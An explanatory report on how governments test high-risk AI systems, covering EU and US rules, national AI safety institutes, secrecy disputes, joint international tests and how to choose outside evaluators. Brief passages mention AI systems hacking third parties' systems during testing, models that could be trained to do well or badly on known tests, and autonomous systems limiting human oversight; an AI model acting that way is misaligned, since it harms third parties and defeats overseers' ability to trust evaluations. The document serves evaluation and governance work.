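# Third-party technical support for government testing of high-risk AI systems

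## High-risk AI, government tests and the need for outside help

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems as regulators, buyers and users, and to protect national security. Testing requires specialist staff, test data, secure computers and access to the systems, and few public agencies have all of these. Research institutes, measurement laboratories, non-profit evaluators and private firms supply some of what agencies lack, mostly as benchmarks, audits and test environments. These organisations are outside bodies, meaning that they help a government test AI but are neither the government agency nor the developer of the system.

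Most of this effort goes into high-risk AI systems, whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because of what it can do. Even a simple statistical tool becomes dangerous when a welfare office relies on it to cut off payments. A general-purpose model can be high-risk whatever its intended use if it could help an attacker break into a power company's network. Law and practice treat these two cases separately, and the two cases call for different tests.

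### High risk by use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines high risk mainly through a list of uses. Its *Annex III* covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries within each area are fairly narrow. Essential services, for example, include systems that score creditworthiness, rank emergency calls or help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, but a bank's tool for detecting financial fraud is exempt. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law.

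Human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list, because it cannot change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. One of the Commission's examples is a police tool that uses restraining orders, social services records and other data to estimate the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but this tool does not qualify because it profiles individuals.

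The obligations attached to the list do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

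The United States has no equivalent statute for the whole market, but federal agencies follow a rule for their own use of AI, set out by the OMB, the White House's budget office, in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under this rule when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, from the control of traffic systems to decisions on asylum, and an official who thinks a use does not fit must justify that in writing.

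The number of AI uses classed as high-impact depends heavily on the words "principal basis". Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the number of high-impact uses at 445. The Brookings researchers also matched entries from the two latest inventories and found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not class as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

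The definition leaves room for interpretation in hiring. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, yet the federal personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Europe's list explicitly includes tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. An outside tester should therefore check what staff do with the output before accepting an agency's label. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the Small Business Administration needs to classify its high-impact uses better.

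### High risk by capability

A list of uses works badly for a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, because it has no single intended purpose. Testers start from possible harms instead. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, gives priority to help with chemical and biological misuse, to cyber attacks, and to systems that act autonomously in ways that might limit human oversight. The institute's staff trace how an ability could lead to a harm, such as how skill at coding could lead to an attack on infrastructure. They then look for a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some protective action. For a biological risk, it is more useful to know whether the model removes a barrier that now stops would-be attackers than whether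 it can pass a biology exam, but it is also much harder to establish.

The cyber risk is already real. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into third parties' systems during testing, before any criminal had obtained the AI systems.

One system can carry both kinds of risk. A benefits office that uses a frontier model to handle claims is putting a highly capable model to a listed use. Even if a security test shows that the model gives no useful help with a pathogen, the model may still wrongly refuse a widow's pension.

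### Four roles and the decisions behind them

A regulator tests a system to decide whether it may enter the market or stay on it, and whether it must change. The EU requires outside help with some of this testing. For some high-risk systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party testing that the law requires before sale. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must entrust those tests to notified bodies, assessment organisations that public authorities have designated for the purpose. The system's provider pays the notified bodies.

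A buyer has to decide whether to sign a contract, on what terms, and later whether to renew it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) describes a new contract clause from the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency. The clause, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026, requires contractors to supply certain documentation and testing methods on request and reserves the government's right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that she did not know exactly what that phrase means. This is also a problem for testers, who cannot write a scoring rule for an undefined criterion. OMB gives buyers fuller instructions in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House (2025) announced together with M-25-21.

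The user must decide only whether to put this system to work on this task, with these staff, and whether to keep it running. For high-impact uses, OMB requires an impact assessment, tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and monitoring afterwards. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk. Those uses may have been tested anyway, but an outsider cannot tell.

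A security evaluator tests what a hostile or careless person could do with a model and how well its safeguards hold. The results help a government decide which defences to strengthen and help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release. They do not certify that a system is safe, and the AI Security Institute considered the science too young to support a confident assurance of safety. The public may not see the results or even the procedure. The title of Government Executive's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) suggests this is true of the new US process for advanced models.

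A test designed for one of these decisions is rarely enough for another. For example, a notified body's approval covers whether a product complies with the law, but a police force that buys the product still has to find out whether it works on the force's own records.

### Benchmark, audit and test environment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The AI Security Institute, for instance, gives models open-ended questions in a dangerous field. A second model grades the answers against a rubric from experts, and the institute uses the experts' own scores to calibrate the grading. A tester can use a benchmark to compare a system with another system, or with a human, on those tasks, but cannot tell from the score alone what will happen in use. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests in isolation, since they do not mirror how people use a model.

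An audit checks a system, its records and its developer's practices against stated criteria. An inspection by the EU's AI Office can serve as an audit, since officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. Auditors can establish whether a developer did what the law requires or what it claims to have done, but they will learn much less about how the system performs on cases nobody recorded.

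A test environment is the simulated, laboratory or fenced-off setting in which a system runs during a test. In the "capture the flag" exercises that the AI Security Institute uses, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) has to find a hidden marker in a target computer system. The tester sees whether the agent can complete the task, which written questions would not reveal. But unless the environment includes a security team that notices the intrusion and responds, the tester can't tell whether the agent would succeed against a company that has one.

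That last gap is between the test environment and operational conditions, meaning the people, data, equipment, rules and opponents involved in a system's real use. For the domestic violence tool, these might include restraining orders that a clerk enters two days late, an officer with ten minutes to read the result, and an abuser who knows what to hide. A laboratory test on complete, tidy case files would miss all three.

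### What governments lack

The first constraint on government testing is a shortage of staff with AI expertise. Brookings counted more than 56,000 listings for technical jobs in the US federal government since 2016, and just under 3% of them mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to the report's publication in April 2026, only 160 listings for full-time posts explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the builder. The typical agency is thus evaluating a system built with outside help, and has few staff who could have built it themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) observes that the government is shedding experts just as it adopts AI, and proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. If courts agreed, agencies would need many more competent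 auditors than they have. EU law requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause guarantees no particular number of posts.

Test data are a more awkward problem, because governments often hold the right data but cannot use them freely. To check whether a benefits tool discriminates, a tester may need to know claimants' ethnicity or health. The Digital Omnibus extends the legal permission to process such data to organisations that use AI systems, but only for detecting and correcting bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Security tests need information about likely attackers and their methods, which a state may have but most outside bodies do not. Testers also need test data that developers have never seen, because a model trained on the test data will look accurate in testing but perform worse in use. OMB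 tells agencies to guard against this.

The developer often decides whether an agency gets access to a model. Under OMB's memorandum, an agency without the code, model or data must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back. Sending the data reveals the test to the vendor, so the agency cannot safely reuse those items. The AI Office is better placed because it can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems and explain them. For frontier models in general, however, Csernatoni (2026) argues in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that developers keep considerable power over the terms of their own scrutiny.

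Both kinds of high-risk system require secure computing. Personal records need to be protected from leaks, and a model with hacking skills needs to be kept on a network isolated from other people's networks. The 2026 incidents suggest that even the richest developers find this isolation difficult.

Governments also struggle to test systems quickly enough. The AI Security Institute estimated that a light round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the AI, can take several weeks. The vendor may update the product in that time, and a significant update can make the earlier results misleading. Taylor, who runs an AI company, argues that capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them and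 wants public, standardised testing tools. He has a professional interest in the subject, but the institute's timetable supports his point about the difficulty of keeping up.

### Who the outside bodies are

Universities and research institutes devise new test methods and have deep knowledge of particular fields, such as medicine or policing. Measurement laboratories work out how to measure a property repeatably and how uncertain the result is. In the United States, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are non-profit research bodies that work for a government sponsor under limits on outside work. National laboratories have secure facilities and scientists who understand weapons and dangerous materials. Non-profit evaluators focus on frontier models. Commercial firms sell audits, red-teaming and testing software, sometimes to the developers whose products a government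 wants to examine. Notified bodies carry out the product assessments that EU law requires. AI safety institutes are a borderline case because they are state bodies, but they evaluate advanced AI and can do much the same job as an outside laboratory for a ministry that needs a model tested.

### The order of the work

The agency begins by dividing the tasks among itself, the outside body and the developer, because the terms on data and access limit what anyone can test later. Benchmarking usually comes next, since it takes relatively little effort and shows where to look more closely. Auditors then examine the system's records and its developer's practices. Engineers use those findings to build a test environment around the failures that matter, and the testers compare it with operational conditions. This comparison is the hardest step and the one that most often sends people back to rebuild.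 Field trials, on real cases and with safeguards for the people affected, make sense only after these steps. The government makes the final decision. For a high-impact use in a US agency, OMB requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, and that person is an agency official regardless of who ran the tests.

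## What national AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is the closest thing a government has to its own laboratory for frontier models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists the ten members of a network of such bodies that began in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some names have since dropped the word "safety", though the work has changed less. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the network itself uses the name in NIST's title.

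### Tests, methods and borrowed expertise

Developers give institutes early access to some models so that staff can test them before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model could do for an attacker who gets around its refusals, which they cannot learn if the model refuses their requests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

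Testing after release is easiest to arrange when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download and run it, so the institute needs no agreement with the developer. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna quoted this finding in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

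Institute staff also develop testing methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, and has published guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, the statistics of model evaluations, and monitoring deployed systems. This work reaches more people than any single test, because an agency or a private laboratory can follow the guidance without access to the institute's models or staff.

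CAISI draws on specialists from across the government. Its taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was set up when the institute still had its original name, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Members can take part in evaluations as well as comment on them. An expert from the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, can judge whether an answer would help a weapons programme, which a software engineer at a standards agency usually cannot do.

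Help from outside government includes CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy-preserving software, and a consortium of outside organisations run by NIST. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reports that NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, changed its scope and called for new members. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. That agreement is one of the institute's few links to the everyday uses of AI that make up most of the government's high-risk systems.

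### Money, legal power and access to models

CAISI is small for the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan that CAISI must spread over two years. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much money, or a little under $90 million.

Neither body can compel a developer to do anything, so both need developers' consent to see a closed model before release. The UK institute seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer also compared the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.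 The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers choose what to include in these documents and classified findings would not appear.

The EU AI Office has legal rights of access and inspection that the other two lack, so it can get evidence from an unwilling company. British or American testers would have to work from the outside or hope that another part of government stepped in. But because the AI Office is a regulator with a testing function, a developer has good reason to be more guarded with it than with a laboratory that cannot punish anyone.

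Smaller institutes differ most in whether they have the equipment to run tests. Singapore's has its own testing platform, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), and has used it to run tests for other countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found that Kenya's has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but found no public record of dedicated computing power. A team without its own computing power needs another institute, a cloud provider or a developer to run its tests.

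### The US institute from 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover any other frontier developer.

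In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI would still evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks. Lutnick also directed it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The statement assigned CAISI to lead "unclassified" evaluations, a word that became important a year later.

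By March 2026 the emphasis on industry was clear. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Readers of CAISI's evaluations should bear in mind that CAISI also has a mandate to promote the industry it evaluates.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. On 5 May, under his successor Chris Fall, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated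 terms. The new agreements also support testing in classified environments, so in practice CAISI was not limited to unclassified work. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

President Trump then moved the centre of cyber testing elsewhere with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process is meant to measure the cyber capabilities of models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model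 it is working on is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

NIST's director is only consulted on this, and the order does not mention CAISI. The benchmarking process does not cover biological or chemical risks, which remained part of CAISI's mission. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

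The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the policy but accused the administration of rebuilding what it had hastily dismantled in its first year, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026).

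Developers still had reason to cooperate, because the administration was willing to use other powers. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. Even a competent and timely evaluation by a testing body may make no difference if no one has to read it before deciding.

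In the week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

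The halt cannot have been complete, because NIST lists CAISI assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June) and GLM-5.3 (released on 14 August). The joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also appeared in this period. The pattern fits a policy of publishing assessments of foreign models but not American ones, although no official has publicly described the policy that way.

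Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

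On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. CAISI also got another name in the autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The institute still makes voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations.

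### Secrecy and the objections to it

There is a good security case for keeping some of this work secret. Hackers could use a realistic set of hacking tasks, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them. A hostile state could use a detailed report on what a model can do to decide which model is worth stealing. The NSA also has expertise and information about attackers that a standards agency lacks. Even Republican senator Ted Budd, a critic of the halt, granted much of this in a letter of 26 June, citing the risks of theft by adversaries and of state attempts to poison AI systems' data (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

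However, secrecy does not guarantee safety. The Congressional Research Service observed that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers and testing organisations, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. He wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, with neither replacing the other.

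Khanna set out the Democratic objection in a letter of 13 August. He asked Lutnick to justify removing two directors, taking down the web pages on testing agreements and blocking assessment reports. He was especially concerned about propaganda. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results as appropriate. According to press reports he cited, the latest evaluations left this out. If so, the halt affected even work the administration had specifically requested.

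Groups outside Congress objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from both left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework for security, but they want its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also argue that showing the rules only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the White House had generally excluded those developers from its preview.

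Security is a reason to withhold test items, thresholds and findings that an attacker could exploit. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the procedure, meaning who may ask for a review, how long the review lasts, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them. Because the White House is withholding an unclassified framework, outside bodies also cannot design tests to fit its rules.

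### What Congress might add

Several bills from the first half of 2026 would strengthen CAISI, mostly by modest amounts. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the institute's existing role into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish the institute. According to Transformer, the bill would raise funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. It would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. *S. 3952* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill on AI standards, has been with the commerce committee since February.

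The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing and overseeing private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would set the standard for outside bodies and would need to do less of the testing itself. By the summer the draft was unlikely to pass whole because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

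A separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain AI systems to be evaluated before deployment. It comes closest to addressing the concerns of welfare claimants and job applicants, whom CAISI's tests for cyber and biological risks do little to protect.

### The joint tests and who ran them

The international network has published three joint tests, which show what institutes can do together and how unevenly they divide the work. Adan and colleagues used the reports to record the role of each of the ten institutes in each test, for a total of 29 records because the United States did not take part in the third. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), centers on the distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, while infrastructure authority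 means control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The United States ran one benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report names only these three countries, which led the exercise, so the other members' contributions are unknown.

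The second exercise, in February 2025, had a multilingual part led by Singapore with Japan and a cybersecurity part led by the United Kingdom. For the multilingual part, Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked them. The automated scorer disagreed with the humans more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and the rate reached 18.9% in Japanese.

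In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the United Kingdom again led on cybersecurity. Automated scoring was much less reliable in this round. It disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute represented Telugu or Hindi, because India is not a member of the network.

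Adan and colleagues compiled totals showing how the work was divided across the three exercises. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three, and the other eight institutes each have one in two. The table counts exercises. "Designed" means that an institute led all or part of an exercise, or contributed something new such as tasks, measures or its own variations on the tests.

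| Institutes | Ran models | Designed | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Among the institutes that did not lead one, Australia's did the most, running its own tests in Mandarin in the second exercise and cyber evaluations in the third. The EU AI Office ran cyber evaluations in the third exercise but designed none of them, even though it has stronger legal powers than CAISI or the UK institute.

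Kenya's part grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, a multilingual test, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For the third, which tested agents, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the accompanying tools. France's was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Singapore's platform and supplied the scoring method. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

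There is no record of Canada running one either. Its staff translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and Farsi in the third, and helped analyse the cyber results. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain who gets to run the tests. Adan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the exercises allocate work, which seems right but incomplete.

The absence of a model run from the records is weak evidence about what an institute can do. Some roles may have gone unreported, and the leaders of an exercise may have described their own work more fully than anyone else's. The documents also do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to specialise in languages. Specialisation is plausible because Japan, which ran its own tests in February 2025, has no record of running any in July, and it is unlikely to have lost the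 ability in five months.

The poor scoring in Kiswahili also has no proven cause. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools, but they do not claim that this caused the errors. Their broader finding, that independence follows control of infrastructure, is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The study is most useful to a government choosing a partner as a list of questions to ask in advance: who will run the models, whether the government can repeat the test after the exercise ends, and whether it may publish its own account.

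### What to give an institute and what to keep elsewhere

An institute is well suited to classified work because its staff can work with intelligence agencies, use information about real attackers and test in secure facilities, which a university department can rarely do. The institute need not lead the work, and in the United States the NSA now leads it for cyber capabilities. But an institute with links to outside researchers can bring their methods into classified testing and publish the results that carry no risk. Budd proposes this kind of cooperation between CAISI and the NSA.

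An institute is also well suited to negotiating access agreements with developers. A developer would rather negotiate with one trusted office than with a dozen agencies, and it is more likely to hand over a version of its model without safeguards if it knows who will hold it. An agency that joins the institute's evaluation gets access it might never have obtained alone. The risk is that every agency relying on the institute is affected if it is disrupted, as CAISI was when it lost its director, its web pages and its permission to publish within a few months.

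Working on common methods may be the best use of a small institute's time. Guidance on uplift studies is easy to share, and laboratories that follow the same procedure can compare their results. The joint tests provide evidence that a scoring method that works in English may fail in Telugu, and no national body could easily produce that evidence alone. Institutes should have native speakers check a sample of automated scores in each language before anyone relies on them.

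An institute cannot test most of the systems that governments use. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations by May 2026 covered frontier models, while federal agencies have hundreds of high-impact uses of AI. Many of these depend on an agency's own records, rules and staff, which CAISI knows little about. The agency has to test those uses itself or hire an outside body that knows the field. An institute can help by supplying a method. CAISI can also help earlier, when agencies are choosing what to buy, through its agreement with the General Services Administration.

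An institute also has only the authority the law gives it. CAISI and the UK institute can find and report a dangerous flaw, but someone else has to order the fix or stop the release. A ministry that expects to defend a decision in court or before a parliament needs evidence it can show, and an institute's staff may not be free to release theirs. Before testing starts, the ministry should settle in writing whether the evidence can be released, and commission a separate outside test if the institute cannot agree to that.

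## Choosing an outside body and setting its terms

An agency that needs more than an institute can offer must decide which parts of a test to outsource, who should do them and on what conditions. These choices depend on one another. A university may be best able to assess a welfare system's errors but have no secure place to store claimants' records. Even a well-chosen tester will achieve little if the contract allows four days for the work and lets the vendor decide what to publish.

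### Criteria for dividing the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and colleagues, describes four ways a government can get a test built. An AI safety institute can build the test alone, which protects secrets but takes a lot of staff and money. It can hire experts to build the test jointly. It can fund a third party to work independently, which encourages experimentation but leaves officials knowing less about how the test was developed. Or the AI company can build the test itself, which is cheap and draws on full knowledge of the model, but the company has an obvious interest in a good result.

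The memo's abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing among these, but its numbered lists contain eight. The ninth may be how uncertain the risk is, which is also a factor in the worked examples.

Four of the listed criteria concern the risk. The people who build the test need expertise in the subject, such as virology or disinformation. They may also need security clearances, but the memo warns against overestimating this need, because a test of how well a model helps a biologist troubleshoot a laboratory method requires no classified data. If the need is urgent, because harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest competent body should do the work. The more important it is to prevent the harm, the more closely the test builder's incentives must match the public's. For this last point, the memo draws on nine case studies of auditing in other industries, where public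 bodies or publicly appointed private ones tended to have a larger role when risks were high and information was sensitive, though this made the auditing somewhat less efficient.

The other four criteria concern the method. The first is whether a test works on any model or requires repeated access to a specific one. If a developer plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), attackers will be able to retrain it, so the people building the test must be able to do the same. The other three are the cost of development, the technical skills required, and how easily a government could verify that the test works. Verification is easier when the builders document their work, follow an existing standard or use a method that other researchers have replicated.

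Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. The agency first identifies which bodies can build the test, then asks which of them would be fastest or most efficient and which are independent enough for the stakes. If a capable body has a conflict of interest, the agency should ask whether, and how soon, it would notice if the test did not work.

The memo is about building tests. An agency can have someone else run the tests and interpret the results, but it should then require detailed records, since nobody can interpret a score properly without knowing how the test works.

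### Three tasks, three different answers

One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The test requires rare expertise, extensive access to the model, and possibly classified information, and the potential harm to the public is very large. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that an institute or another public body should build the test in-house with the government's weapons experts. A national laboratory can supply such experts.

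They give a different answer for the risk that a model will help an attacker use information that is already public. An uplift study can measure that risk, and it requires biologists but no secrets or special access. In this case they recommend funding several third parties, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to build tests that outsiders can verify. They recommend the same for cyber misuse when testers can work through a model's ordinary interface. An agency commissioning a "weapons test" should therefore check whether it can split the work, because cleared specialists are scarce and it makes little sense to use them on a part that a university biosecurity group could do.

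A safety test in one language has almost the opposite requirements. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model will help with fraud when the request is in Kiswahili. Nobody needs a clearance, and ordinary access to the model is enough for most of the work. The agency does need native speakers who know how local frauds work and someone who can build a reliable scoring method. A university in a country where people speak Kiswahili is a natural choice.

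Checking the work is the difficult part, because an agency with no Kiswahili speakers cannot tell a good test from a bad translation. It should pay a second group of speakers to mark a sample again. In the international joint tests, Kenyan staff wrote tasks that Singapore ran with its own scoring method. A better contract would give the language team a budget for computing and a say in the scoring rules as well as the questions.

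For a system that selects benefit claims for fraud checks or tells police where to patrol, testers need to understand casework, the relevant law and the statistics of discrimination. They also need the agency's records, the score at which staff act, and evidence of what staff did next. These usually matter more than the model's internals. The records are sensitive but not classified, so a university with a secure data room may qualify. Verification is fairly easy if a second analyst can rerun the work on the same records. The test may be more urgent than a weapons test, since a faulty benefits system could already be costing people their income.

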